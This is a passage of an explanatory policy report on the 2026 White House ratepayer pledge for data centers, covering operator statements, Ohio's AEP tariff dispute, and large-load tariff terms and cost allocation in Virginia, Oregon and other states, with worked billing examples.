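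The publicity might not work. In a Gallup poll that Klaus and MacCarthy cite, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers. Half of those opponents cited the use of resources, but only 15% cited higher utility bills or energy costs. If those answers are a guide, even a pledge that protected every household bill would leave most of the opposition in place. In Indiana, at least 17 counties had temporary moratoriums on data centers when Braun signed.

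### Data centers in the November races

Data centers became an issue in the Texas governor's race. Opposition to them had spread into rural areas that normally vote Republican, and some of the frustration was with Abbott, who was running for another term. Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic nominee, campaigned on the issue. "We're all footing the bill. There are no rules," she said of data centers, in remarks Boak quoted on the day Abbott's name appeared on the pledge.

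"No rules" was an exaggeration, because Texas had enacted Senate Bill 6 a year earlier. But Hinojosa had a point about electricity bills. The commission had not finished changing how Texas divides grid costs, and its deadline fell after the election. The next regular legislative session, in which Abbott promised to put the new protections into law, also fell after the election. Texans therefore had to vote on a promise about their electricity bills before they could see the rates.

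Abbott signed a pledge that Trump was promoting on national television. The next day, Abbott issued a long release about Texas regulators that did not mention the pledge. He was facing an election and evidently thought voters would care more about what the state commission was doing.

In Georgia, the down-ballot races for the Public Service Commission mattered most for electric bills. Democrats had won two seats on the previously all-Republican commission in 2025, in an election widely seen as a verdict on power bills. Two of the five seats were up again in November 2026, one held by one of those Democrats, who had to run again, and the other open. Analysts at Jefferies, an investment bank, had downgraded the stock of Georgia Power's parent after the 2025 vote. In June they said they would keep the lower rating for a while, largely because the result of the next election was uncertain.

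Term limits barred Kemp and DeWine from running again in 2026, so Georgia and Ohio, two of the largest data center states among the signers, were due to have new governors in January 2027.

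## What data center operators promised, and what they argue before regulators

Many of the data center companies that joined the pledge in July are landlords, often to the hyperscalers that signed in March. For a leased building, the risk to households depends on whether the landlord or the tenant owes the utility for electricity.

### Who signs the utility contract

A hyperscaler that owns its data center deals directly with the utility. Google published its approach on the day it signed the pledge. *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Corio, 2026) described a capacity commitment framework, under which Google commits to pay for the capacity it asks a utility to provide. Google still owes the money if it later needs fewer servers at a site, and it can easily afford it.

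A leased data center involves two contracts, a service agreement with the utility and a lease with the tenant. The developer usually signs the service agreement, often through a company it sets up for that one site. A tenant that takes a whole building normally reimburses the developer for electricity at cost, while an operator that rents racks and rooms to dozens of customers is more likely to include the cost in its prices. Some large tenants contract directly with the utility, so the developer has no part in the electric bill.

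Developers often line up power before they have a tenant. Prologis, the world's largest developer of industrial property, already had utility contracts for 1.3 gigawatts (1,300 MW) in 2024, according to Bisnow's *Prologis Puts Power First As It Prepares $8B Data Center Push*. Its data center chief, Chris Curtis, called "acquiring large power" central to its strategy. Prologis's president later told investors that all the power it could deliver over the next three years was "already in dialogue with customers," according to Bisnow's *Prologis Explores New Capitalization Strategies To Fuel Growing Data Center Business*. Such talks don't commit a customer to a lease, and a utility may have to start building well before anyone signs one.

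The other danger is that the tenant leaves. Suppose a developer leases out the 500 MW data center from the earlier example, which costs the invented utility $200 million a year to serve. The developer has promised the utility full payment for 20 years, but the tenant's lease lasts only ten. The utility also holds a $300 million letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the developer doesn't. The table shows who pays the $2 billion due in the second ten years.

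| After year 10 | Tenant | Developer or its bank | Other customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tenant renews | $2,000 million | nothing | nothing |
| The tenant leaves and the developer keeps paying | nothing | $2,000 million | nothing |
| The tenant leaves and the developer's company for the site fails | nothing | $300 million | up to $1,700 million |

Other customers could owe at most $1.7 billion, and less if the utility finds a new customer for the site. Unless the tenant guaranteed the developer's contract, it owes nothing after it leaves, regardless of its wealth. In the bottom row, households' protection depends on the size of the letter of credit and on whether the developer's parent company covers the subsidiary's obligations.

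The March pledge did not address leased data centers. Trump's proclamation, in the Federal Register (2026), describes a guarantee from "leading United States hyperscalers and AI companies." In the White House text, the companies' third commitment, to pay whether or not they use the power, applies "wherever they build data centers," and a hyperscaler that rents a building has not built it. At a leased site, the only company that owed the utility might therefore be the developer, which had not made the pledge. If the tenant was not one of the seven signers, neither company had made any promise.

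The July signatures closed part of this gap by adding what the White House calls "the developers who actually build the facilities." But the five commitments don't specify how landlord and tenant split the bill or what happens when a lease ends. On the same page, the White House still explains the pledge in terms that fit a company with its own buildings: "If a hyperscaler wants the power, they pay for the power." It doesn't matter to households which of the two companies pays, as long as one of them is obligated to pay and can afford it.

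### What the operators said on signing

Equinix (2026) gave the most specific account. Two weeks after the event, it announced a contract with Central Georgia Electric Membership Corporation, a customer-owned cooperative that had also signed the pledge, for a data center in Hampton, Georgia. Equinix will pay up front for the first grid upgrades, including a new substation and two high-voltage lines. It will also cover what the cooperative commits to spend on further upgrades and new power supply for the project, "including unforeseen or shifting costs." Under the 20-year "take-or-pay" contract, Equinix owes the cooperative's full cost of serving the power it reserved, even if it uses less.

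The contract is close to an ideal solution to the leasing problem, because Equinix itself owes the money, whatever its tenants do. Equinix did not disclose the price or the number of megawatts, so outsiders cannot check whether the payments match the costs. The pledge probably did not produce the contract in two weeks. Equinix said the agreement builds on earlier ones with PG&E in San Jose and ComEd in northern Illinois.

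Rowan Digital Infrastructure, a developer that works with hyperscale customers, named several mechanisms but no project. In a July 28 post, Rowan (2026) supported minimum bills and listed letters of credit, deposits and contributions toward construction among the ways it might back its commitments. Unlike most signers, it also said what it opposes: "duplicative or punitive charges" and "double recovery of costs."

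Double recovery is a fair complaint when it happens. If a developer pays $60 million up front for a substation and the utility also includes that $60 million in the rates used to set the developer's minimum bill, the developer pays for the substation twice. Whether a charge is "punitive" is less clear, because a large exit fee that looks punitive to the developer looks like insurance to the customers who would otherwise pay for the abandoned equipment. Rowan wants its obligations to be "reasonable, proportional, and aligned with actual utility costs." Nearly everyone in a rate case would agree with that principle but disagree about the amount.

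The other operators mostly endorsed the principle. Vantage Data Centers (2026) gave the fullest list of costs, saying that companies that create demand should pay for "energy, grid upgrades and related utility costs" rather than shift them to other ratepayers, but it named no contract terms. EdgeCore, which serves the largest cloud and internet companies, repeated the five commitments and said it already follows them. It offers "ready-for-occupancy" campuses as well as ones built to order, so for some of its sites it matters who pays before a tenant arrives.

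QTS (2026), which the investment firm Blackstone owns, made a narrower promise than Vantage. It supported funding infrastructure "without shifting project-related costs to residential customers." Taken literally, that would allow costs to be shifted to other customers, such as shops or factories, and "project-related" leaves out any effect that a data center's demand has on regional power prices. QTS probably didn't choose each word with that in mind, but its wording still leaves open who would pay.

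QTS added that "we should be held accountable." Its statement gives one concrete example of covering its own costs, a set of road and traffic upgrades near its campus in Eagle Mountain, Utah. Agreements with Alliant Energy in Wisconsin, which the statement does not mention, may be better evidence. The White House credited data center developers, including QTS, with covering all the energy and infrastructure costs of their facilities under those agreements, alongside a five-year rate freeze.

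Prologis worded its promise the most carefully. It said that where its project causes an upgrade, it will work through "applicable utility processes" so that the costs are "identified and appropriately allocated," with the goal of protecting existing ratepayers. This is a promise to take part in the process that decides who pays, which Prologis would have to do anyway. Curtis also sits on the board of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, which argues for lighter terms in those proceedings.

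Digital Realty signed the pledge, and *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026) names it alongside Equinix and Prologis. The chamber of commerce in Loudoun County, at the heart of Virginia's data center market, praised Digital Realty and 11 other data center companies among its members for signing. It said they would pay for the generation and grid infrastructure their facilities need, but did not describe how any of them would do so. Crusoe, by contrast, could point to its own gas plant in Texas.

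The Data Center Coalition's members include data center tenants, among them Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the developers that act as landlords. The coalition itself is not on the White House list. In its *DCC Statement on Ratepayer Protection Pledge 2.0* (2026), its president, Josh Levi, said on July 23 that the industry's commitment to being a responsible partner "includes paying our full energy costs." He did not specify a mechanism for doing so, but promised to work with regulators on "solutions that protect ratepayers."

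His statement on the March pledge had been a little firmer. In the Data Center Coalition's *DCC Statement on White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, Levi said the industry would work with regulators and utilities "to ensure that those costs are not passed on to other customers." His later statement lacks that clause, but one omission from a press statement doesn't mean much. The harder question is what counts as a data center's "full energy costs," which the coalition had already spent two years arguing about in Ohio.

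### What the industry argued in Ohio

AEP Ohio, the American Electric Power subsidiary that serves the data centers around Columbus, proposed a large-load tariff, a set of prices and contract terms for very big customers. By October 2024, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio had two rival settlements to consider. The Data Center Coalition backed one, while AEP Ohio backed the other, along with the commission's staff and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for residential customers.

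Both sides accepted that data centers should make commitments but disagreed about their size. AEP Ohio's version would hold data centers to its requirements for up to 12 years, including four years in which their demand builds up. The Consumers' Counsel called the coalition's version "pro-industry, anti-consumer," and said it had shorter contracts, lower exit fees and lower demand charges, according to Utility Dive. In the table above, a shorter contract or a smaller exit fee leaves more of the $2 billion for other customers to pay.

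The coalition replied that AEP Ohio's version would inflate costs for "a targeted subset of customers," discourage investment in the state, and add red tape for power plants that data centers build on their own sites. The last objection has some force because the pledge asks companies to bring their own supply.

The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) chose AEP Ohio's version on July 9, 2025. Its chair, Jenifer French, called it "a well-balanced package" that protects other customers and lets data centers thrive (PUCO, 2025). The coalition's director of energy policy told a public radio reporter that the group was "very disappointed," and WYSU (2025) described the winning plan as the one with the more stringent up-front costs.

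The coalition asked the commission to reconsider. It called the settlement "a knee-jerk, reactive response to the surge of data center interest" and said it unlawfully discriminated against data centers because of their line of business. It also argued that AEP Ohio had never presented formal studies to support its claims, as News From The States reported. In September, the commission refused to reopen the case.

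The next challenge came from other large customers. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025) announced an appeal that November. The tariff does not cover the association's members, but the association fears that if a commission can write special terms for one kind of heavy user, it can write them for steel mills next. Mahoning Matters reported AEP's response that firm contracts prevent stranded investment, meaning equipment that a utility builds for customers who never arrive or who leave early. The case was before the court in March 2026, according to The Center Square's *Power company's data center tariffs before Ohio Supreme Court* (2026).

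On August 5, 2026, after AEP Ohio had signed the pledge, the commission acted again, this time on a way data centers can raise other customers' bills even when no new substation is built. Ohioans may choose their own electricity supplier, and AEP Ohio buys power at auction for its customers who don't. A data center that drops its supplier can join this default pool. If a new 500 MW customer raised the auction price by half a cent per kilowatt-hour, a household in the pool that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $50 more a year.

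Under the order, a data center must give 180 days' notice before it returns to default service, and AEP Ohio will then hold a separate auction for it, according to The VW Independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026). The commission said in a release published by the Athens County Independent that this was meant to keep the cost of serving the data center from falling on other customers in the pool. None of the operators' July statements mentioned this risk, though a company could keep every promise about substations and power lines and still raise other customers' bills by returning to the shared pool.

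Two weeks later, five data center companies put up $8.4 million for bill relief in AEP Ohio's territory (Shillcock, 2026, *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit*). AEP said each $1 million would help about 2,600 people, or roughly $385 a person and about 21,000 people in all. The money helps those who receive it but doesn't change how costs are divided.

### Friendlier positions in Texas and PJM

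Operators have been more supportive of regulation in Texas. After signing the pledge, Prologis said it supported Governor Abbott's plan for closer review of data center projects, calling it a "measured path" that lets investment continue. Equinix welcomed Abbott's standards, which cover grid costs among other things, and said they were consistent with how it already operates. Both companies gave their support before Texas had finished deciding how to divide the cost of its grid, so neither yet knew how much the standards would cost.

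In the PJM region, the coalition joined several governors and Exelon, a large utility company, in a proposal that relied on incentives for data centers to connect to the grid responsibly. A bipartisan group of state legislators endorsed the idea but added a requirement that data centers pay for their own electricity demand, in case incentives alone fell short. NRDC, an environmental group that supported the legislators' version, describes the addition in *Bipartisan Group of State Legislators Urge PJM to Adopt Ratepayer Protections*. This doesn't prove that the coalition opposed the requirement, but the proposal it joined did not include one, despite the coalition's commitment to "paying our full energy costs."

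### Whether rules should name data centers

The coalition's main legal and political argument goes beyond any one tariff, and it is a better argument than its critics usually admit. It has three steps:

1. Customers should pay the costs they cause.
2. A customer's effect on the grid depends on how much power it needs, when and where, and any large customer can have the same effect as a data center.
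3. A rule that applies only to data centers therefore treats customers who cause the same costs differently, which is discrimination.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, which regulators call cost causation and Rowan endorsed by name. The second step is true of the equipment, since a 100 MW factory and a 100 MW data center on the same site could need the same substation. A household that ends up paying for that substation is no better off if the customer is an aluminum plant.

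The Ratepayer Protection Act, a House bill, would have states consider making large customers pay for the power plants and lines they need. It initially covered any project of 100 MW or more. Microsoft endorsed the bill in June while the coalition was still "reviewing the details," according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*. The coalition endorsed it later that week. Manufacturers then asked the committee to limit the bill to "large computational load," arguing that they compete globally and had not caused the recent jump in demand, as Argus Media's *House committee advances data center power bill* (2026) reported.

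The manufacturers won in July, when the committee's leaders rewrote the bill to cover only data centers. Davidson (2026), in *House committee narrows data center energy bill*, predicted that the change could anger the industry and invite lawsuits. The committee passed the bill 52–0. In a July 22 statement quoted by Twyman in *Trump, GOP governors pledge ratepayer protections from data centers*, Levi objected that the changes "single out the data center industry" and leave Americans exposed to the cost of growth in other industries. The next day he welcomed the expanded pledge, which also names only data centers but is voluntary.

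The reply is that data centers differ from other large customers in ways that affect cost, even when the substation is the same. In *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (Castor, 2026), Florida Representative Kathy Castor, a Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, pointed to their size, saying that a single large data center can set off "massive upgrades" to power plants, transmission lines and local transformers.

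Requests for power from AEP Ohio arrived fast and proved unreliable. Developers' plans at one point added up to 30,000 MW of new demand, about three times the utility's highest recent peak across all customers. WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court* reported that the figure fell by about four-fifths, to about 5,700 MW, once the tariff required financial commitments. Manufacturers say the drop shows that the utility's forecasts were inflated. They may be right, but if the utility had built for 30,000 MW, its customers would have been left with the bill either way.

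Leasing increases the risk that a large power customer will leave. A steelmaker that builds its own mill loses the mill if it leaves, while a data center tenant can move its computing elsewhere when the lease ends and leave the developer with the utility contract. At an April 2026 hearing, a witness named Falcone warned against giving large customers a "free option," in which they decide whether to use what they requested only after the utility has built it. Power 107's *Energy industry insiders advise lawmakers on supporting AI growth, protecting ratepayers* reported that Falcone recommended minimum payments, deposits and other collateral.

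Those remedies would work on any customer, so the reply is weaker than it looks. Size, speed and the risk of leaving are reasons to demand commitments from any customer that wants a lot of power quickly. A rule can do that with a threshold in megawatts and a deposit based on the customer's credit, without naming an industry. Most of the customers it covered would still be data centers. Naming them mainly spares manufacturers the paperwork, and it gives opponents grounds for a legal challenge. JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*, an analysis of the Ohio order, predicted that challengers would raise equal protection claims, in which a court decides whether a government has a good enough reason to treat one group differently.

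The coalition has a good case on whom the rules should cover, but a weaker one on what they should require. In Ohio, the Consumers' Counsel objected to the length of the contracts and the size of the fees in the coalition's settlement, and extending those terms to every factory in the state would not have made them stronger. The House bill that the coalition endorsed required much less of coalition members than the Ohio tariff did, because states would only have to consider the standard and could then reject it.

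## Large-load tariffs

A large-load tariff sets the same published prices and contract terms for all customers above a certain size, usually tens of megawatts. The terms are stricter than ordinary ones to give utilities more confidence that big new customers will use the power they asked for and keep paying for what the utility built, according to *What is a Large-Load Tariff?*, an explainer from the Smart Electric Power Alliance, an industry nonprofit. The companies' promise to pay "whether they use the electricity or not" depends on terms like these, because without them a utility couldn't bill a company that didn't use the electricity.

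Utilities can also serve a data center under a special contract, which they negotiate with that customer alone. The price is often confidential. DTE Energy's special contract with Green Chile Ventures in Michigan, for example, runs for 19 years with a minimum payment of 80%. Such a contract can protect households as well as any tariff, but it is harder for outsiders to check, and the next developer can negotiate weaker terms.

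A separate rate class matters at an earlier step, when the commission decides which customers share a pool of costs. If the commission moves data centers from the general industrial class into their own, it can measure what they cost to serve and set their prices accordingly. A utility can also adopt a large-load tariff without changing how it divides costs, in which case data centers make long commitments to pay a price that may be too low.

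Regulators approved 29 large-load tariffs in 2025, about twice as many as in the previous seven years combined, Utility Dive reported. On June 30, 2026, the alliance's database held 104 tariffs and service rules, including proposals, in 37 states. Of the 77 in the database in March, 51 had been approved, according to the NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (2026). At least 51 approvals therefore came before Trump announced the governors' signatures. Latitude Media concluded that the pledge's framework largely reflects tariffs that utilities had already adopted or proposed.

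### How the terms work in Virginia

The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) sets out the terms of Dominion Energy's new tariff, Rate Schedule GS-5, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The tariff applies to customers that use or reserve at least 25 MW on one site and whose average use is at least 75% of their peak.

The size threshold identifies customers so large that losing one could raise other customers' bills. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found thresholds from 0.3 MW to 150 MW in a study of 55 tariffs and similar frameworks, the American Public Power Association reported. *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the average threshold has risen sharply since early 2025. A high threshold exempts ordinary factories, but it also gives a developer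 a reason to build a 90 MW data center where the threshold is 100 MW.

#### The minimum demand charge

The minimum demand charge covers the risk that a customer reserves far more power than it uses. Under GS-5, the customer pays for at least 85% of its contracted transmission and distribution capacity and at least 60% of its contracted generation capacity, even if it uses less.

Suppose a data center reserves 100 MW and uses only 40 MW. At invented prices of $8 a month per kilowatt for delivery and $12 for generation, the monthly charges work out as follows:

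- Full charge for 100 MW: 100,000 × ($8 + $12) = $2.0 million
- Payment by use alone: 40,000 × ($8 + $12) = $0.8 million
- Virginia's minimum: 85% × $0.8 million + 60% × $1.2 million = $1.4 million

The rule recovers $0.6 million a month that Dominion would otherwise lose or collect from someone else, but it does not cover another $0.6 million. Both amounts depend on how much of its reserved power the data center uses.

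| Power used | Payment by use alone | Bill under Virginia's rule | Still unpaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $1.40 million | $0.60 million |
| 40 MW | $0.80 million | $1.40 million | $0.60 million |
| 70 MW | $1.40 million | $1.52 million | $0.48 million |
| 100 MW | $2.00 million | $2.00 million | $0 |

The rule helps most when a data center never opens, because the customer still pays 70% of the full charge. A data center that uses all the capacity it reserved pays nothing extra, so an operator confident in its forecasts should not mind the rule much.

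When the data center uses 40 MW, $480,000 of the unpaid $600,000 is for generation. A lower minimum for generation makes some sense because Dominion can sell spare power or use it to serve other customers, while a substation built for an empty data center serves no one. If the spare power brings in less than $480,000 a month, other customers may have to cover the difference. The minimum also excludes what Dominion spends on capacity through PJM.

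Some large customers buy their power from a company other than Dominion. The commission decided that new customers who do this must also pay the generation minimum, because Dominion has to plan and build for years ahead in case they come back. Otherwise, a data center could have avoided the larger part of its minimum bill by switching suppliers.

#### Contract length and ramp-up

Minimum contract lengths address the risk that customers will leave before they have paid for much of the equipment. Virginia requires a contract of 14 years. If the customer stays longer, the minimum charges continue.

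Up to four of the 14 years can be a ramp-up period, in which the customer's commitment grows by at least 20% a year. Operators fill a data center in stages, and the ramp keeps them from paying for 100 MW when only the first hall is open. It also gives households less protection in the early years. If the schedule calls for 40 MW in a given year and the minimum is based on that amount, the customer in the example would owe $560,000 a month, though Dominion might already have built lines for 100 MW.

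With three years' notice, a GS-5 customer may also give up 20% of its contracted capacity at no cost, and another 30% if a second customer agrees to take it over. A data center that cut its contract from 100 MW to 80 MW would lower its minimum to $1.12 million a month. The part of the original $2.0 million not covered by the minimum would grow from $600,000 to $880,000 unless Dominion found another use for the capacity.

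#### Exit fees and collateral

A GS-5 customer that closes or defaults owes an exit fee equal to the minimum charges for the rest of its contract, reduced for any capacity that another customer takes over. With minimum charges of $1.4 million a month, leaving eight years early would cost $134.4 million before any reduction.

A bankrupt company can't pay that fee, so the utility also holds collateral, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit. Virginia requires $1.5 million per megawatt, or $150 million for the 100 MW customer, and releases a fourteenth of it each year. With eight years left, Dominion would hold about $86 million in collateral toward the $134.4 million exit fee.

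A customer with established credit can reduce its collateral by up to 70%. With the full reduction, Dominion would hold only about $26 million at that point. The discount makes sense for Google, which is unlikely to go out of business, but not for a company that a developer set up for one building, unless its parent or the tenant guaranteed the debt. The order allows such guarantees, which would give households some of the protection that the pledge does not provide at leased sites.

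#### Customers the rule does not reach

The contract and collateral terms apply only to customers that sign agreements and start service on or after January 1, 2027. The minimum charges also apply to earlier customers, except those Dominion was already serving before 2016. Existing customers that would come under the new terms may also lower their contracted demand once, without penalty, before the start date. Because Virginia already has so many data centers, these exceptions leave out a lot of equipment Dominion has already built.

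### Whether the pledge asks for more

The pledge appears stricter than Virginia's rule. A company that paid for all the power a utility brought online for it, whether or not it used any, would pay $2.0 million a month in the example instead of $1.4 million, eliminating the exposed $600,000.

But the companies pledged to pay the rates they negotiate with utilities and state governments. If that rate is GS-5, a company that uses 40 MW and pays $1.4 million can reasonably say it has kept its promise. On that reading, the pledge requires nothing beyond the tariff, and a company in a state with a 50% minimum could keep its promise by paying that minimum.

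A company that accepts the broader reading can agree to pay more than the minimum. Equinix did something like this in its take-or-pay contract in Georgia. GS-5 does not prevent a similar promise in Virginia, but a customer's signature on the White House pledge does not give Dominion the right to demand one.

### Terms in other states

Utilities and regulators combine these terms differently. The table compares tariffs and rules in five states. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* describes most of the Ohio terms. The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Order No. 26-154* (2026) sets the terms for Portland General Electric (PGE).

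| Utility | Customers covered | Contract length | What the customer owes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AEP Ohio | Data centers above 25 MW | 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up | At least 85% of contracted demand; three years of payments for leaving early; collateral of 50% of minimum charges unless its credit is strong |
| Dominion, Virginia | Steady users of 25 MW or more | 14 years, including a ramp-up of up to four | At least 85% of delivery and 60% of generation; all remaining minimum charges for leaving early; collateral |
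| Evergy, Missouri | Very large customers | 12 years | For leaving early, charges for 12 months or the rest of the contract, whichever is greater; collateral |
| Georgia Power | Customers above 100 MW | Set in each contract | Set in each contract |
| PacifiCorp, Oregon | Data centers of 20 MW or more | At least 10 years | The cost of serving that customer, under its own contract |
| PGE, Oregon | Data centers of 20 MW or more | At least 10 years | At least 90% of transmission and generation; all of the cost of expanding the distribution system; an exit fee |

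The governors of Virginia and Oregon did not sign the pledge, though their states' commissions wrote some of the most detailed protections in the country. For the 100 MW customer in the example, PGE's 90% minimum would be at least $1.8 million a month, $400,000 more than Virginia's.

AEP Ohio's 85% minimum covers less of the bill than Virginia's rule, though it looks stricter. Ohio customers buy generation separately from delivery, so the minimum would apply only to delivery and guarantee $680,000 of the $800,000 charge. The data center and its supplier would set the terms for the $1.2 million in generation. Data center operators still fought for looser terms in Ohio.

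The exit fees differ more. A customer with eight years left on its contract and the same $1.4 million monthly minimum would owe $134.4 million under Virginia's formula and $50.4 million under a three-year formula like Ohio's. Evergy's formula produces the same fee as Virginia's until the last year of the contract, when it requires a full 12 months of charges even from a customer with two months left.

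Minimum contract terms have become longer. The American Public Power Association reported that the median minimum term in the Berkeley Lab and Brattle sample was five years in older tariffs and 12 years in those utilities have proposed since 2025. Florida Power and Light's minimum is 20 years, while an Arkansas cooperative's is five.

Strict commitments do not necessarily make a state expensive for data centers. E3's *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (2026) calculated the bills of the same hypothetical 25 MW data center under five tariffs, including Dominion's old and new ones and one from Georgia Power. The yearly cost differed materially because of demand charges, energy charges, exposure to wholesale prices and minimum bills. A developer that expects to use all its power will care more about the first three than about a minimum bill it never expects to pay.

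### What happened to AEP Ohio's requests

The drop in requests to AEP Ohio is the clearest measured result of any tariff so far, though it concerns planned demand, not household bills. In the summer of 2025, the utility still had a moratorium on new data centers because 50 customers had asked for a total of 30,000 MW, according to *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026).

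When the tariff took effect, those customers had 45 days to request a formal study, at their own expense, of what it would take to serve them. The law firm Vorys put the estimated fee at $10,000 to $100,000. Developers requested studies covering 13,023 MW at 36 sites. AEP Ohio then showed them its plans and the required contracts. They signed contracts for 5,642 MW, according to New Project Media, which cited a letter the utility sent to the commission on February 12, 2026.

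The often-quoted drop of more than 80% is therefore accurate as a comparison of requests with signed contracts. More than half of the requested power disappeared at the study stage, before anyone had to sign a long contract. Some developers may have read the later terms and given up early, but a fee of $100,000 is trivial next to the cost of a large data center, so many of the requests were probably placeholders. Developers have good reason to ask several utilities for power and build wherever they can get connected first.

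The same problem exists nationally. Klaus and MacCarthy cite an estimate from Sightline Climate, a market research firm, that as much as half of the large data center capacity announced for 2026 might not materialize. A utility that built for every request would leave its customers paying for a lot of unused infrastructure.

How much of that cost the Ohio tariff prevented is less clear. The president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association argued that AEP had given the 30,000 MW figure to the media but never used it as a forecast for planning. According to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), he added that the smaller total had not changed what AEP was telling PJM about future demand. But AEP Ohio's letter said the new total would now go into PJM's transmission planning. If the association is right about the past, households were never going to pay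 for lines to serve 30,000 MW. They still benefit from a forecast based on signed contracts, as long as the utility and PJM use it.

Older contracts limit the benefit of AEP Ohio's tariff. According to EPRI, a utility research institute, the tariff covers agreements signed after it takes effect. AEP Ohio had signed agreements for 12,219 MW of data centers before the tariff, so about two-thirds of the 17,861 MW now under contract falls outside it.

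No data center has yet completed a full contract under one of the new tariffs, and experts told Utility Dive it was too soon to know whether the tariffs work as intended. A real test would come if a large customer ended its contract early and the utility had to collect the exit fee.

### How commissions divide shared costs

A minimum demand charge determines how many kilowatts a data center pays for. The price per kilowatt depends on how the commission divides the utility's shared costs among customers.

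The customer in the earlier example reserves 100 MW at $20 a kilowatt. If serving it actually costs $25 a kilowatt and it uses all 100 MW, it pays $2.0 million a month for service that costs $2.5 million, and other customers cover the remaining $500,000. The minimum charge has no effect because the customer already pays for all the capacity it reserved. A longer contract would extend the shortfall because it locks in the same price.

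#### Virginia's unfinished work

Something like this may be happening in Virginia. The State Corporation Commission's order lists the rate of return that Dominion earned from each customer class in 2024, which is roughly what the class paid above its costs as a share of the investment that serves it. The customers who will make up the GS-5 class produced a return of 6.28%, lower than every class except outdoor lighting. For transmission, their return was 3.01%, while the customers who will remain in their old class, GS-4, produced 22.41%.

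These figures depend on the method Dominion uses to divide costs, and the commission thinks data center growth has made that method out of date. It ordered Dominion to develop three alternatives for its next rate review, in 2027. The order created the new class but largely left open what share of the cost of shared plants and wires its members should pay. It also raised the typical household's bill by $11.24 a month in 2026.

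Clean Virginia, an advocacy group, criticized the decision in the headline of its press release, *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025). That is a little harsh, because the commission would have had trouble setting the new class's share of costs before it had studies of the alternatives. But the critics are right that the minimum charges do not settle the matter. Klaus and MacCarthy count Virginia among the leading states, but they report that Travis Kavulla, a former chairman of Montana's commission, said the Virginia rule might need further adjustment before data centers' rates fully reflect their costs.

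In a separate case, Dominion asked for a higher charge to pay for transmission lines. The commission changed the formula for dividing that cost among customer classes, without any data center signing a new contract. As a result, the increase for a typical household fell from $2.90 a month to $0.94, Utility Dive reported.

#### Oregon's separate class

Oregon has gone further than Virginia in changing both the contract terms and the division of costs. Its 2025 POWER Act requires a separate rate class for data centers of 20 MW or more. Utilities must either charge the class in proportion to the cost of serving it or assign each data center's costs directly to that data center. Each data center must also sign a contract of at least ten years with a minimum payment. The law expires in 2035, according to Moser and Stevens (2026) of the state commission's staff, so some contracts could outlast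 it.

PGE was the first utility to apply the law. Its new class, Schedule 96, also explicitly covers landlords whose tenants run data centers. Data centers of 100 MW or more pay an extra cent per kilowatt-hour, largely to fund efficiency work and repairs for vulnerable households. For a 100 MW site running at full power all year, the charge comes to $8.76 million.

The most unusual part of Schedule 96 is the "peak growth modifier," which is designed to assign more of the cost to the customer groups that are growing the most (Portland General Electric, *PGE secures regulatory approval to ensure data centers pay for the growth*, 2026). In a simplified example, the invented utility from earlier in the report grows from 5,000 MW to 5,500 MW, and new data centers account for 400 MW of the increase. Serving the growth costs $200 million a year.

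| How the utility divides the new $200 million | Data centers pay | Other customers pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By share of total peak demand (400 of 5,500 MW) | $15 million | $185 million |
| By share of growth (400 of 500 MW) | $160 million | $40 million |

Under the ordinary method, data centers cause most of the new spending but pay for about 7% of it, because they are still a small part of total demand. PGE's modifier is more complicated than the calculation in the second row, and the commission changed it before approval, but it also shifts costs toward data centers.

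The new rates took effect on July 8, 2026. Press reports put the increase for data centers at about 30%, or more exactly 29.7% (Samayoa, 2026, *Oregon approves PGE's 29.7% rate hike for data centers under landmark law*). The commission's release, *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers*, gives an average increase of 29%. It also confirms a 1.3% cut for households, which saves a typical household about $1.91 a month.

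Samayoa reported that the increase applied to large industrial users as well as data centers and cryptocurrency companies. But according to the commission's release, industrial customers other than data centers got a 1.4% cut, and commercial customers got a 2.1% cut.

This is good evidence that a separate class can lower household bills, because the commission kept the total that PGE collects, which it had set in earlier cases, and only divided it differently. The household saving is small because the extra money from a few data centers is spread over nearly all the rest of PGE's 963,000 customers.

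Data centers still pay much less per kilowatt-hour than households do. Before the change, they paid about 8 cents, while households paid close to 20, according to OPB's *Portland General Electric's data center customers to pay more for electricity* (2026). A 29% increase brings their rate to a little over 10 cents. Some of the remaining gap is fair, since a data center buys power in bulk and makes little use of the wires on residential streets. Parties to rate cases often argue over how much of the gap is fair.

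The saving may not last long. On July 31, *Portland General Electric proposes to raise residential rates by nearly 4%* (Samayoa, 2026) reported that PGE had proposed charging the average household another $8.33 a month, more than four times what that household had just saved because of the new class. Data centers' rates would rise by nearly 8%. The Oregon Citizens' Utility Board, a consumer group, said PGE had improved how it assigns costs to data centers but still put too much of the total on households. The commission expects to decide in June 2027.

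The two changes are compatible because households can pay a smaller share of PGE's costs and still get a higher bill if those costs grow fast enough. PGE wants money for projects such as building new substations and replacing transmission lines more than a century old. A separate class affects who pays for these projects but doesn't make them cheaper.

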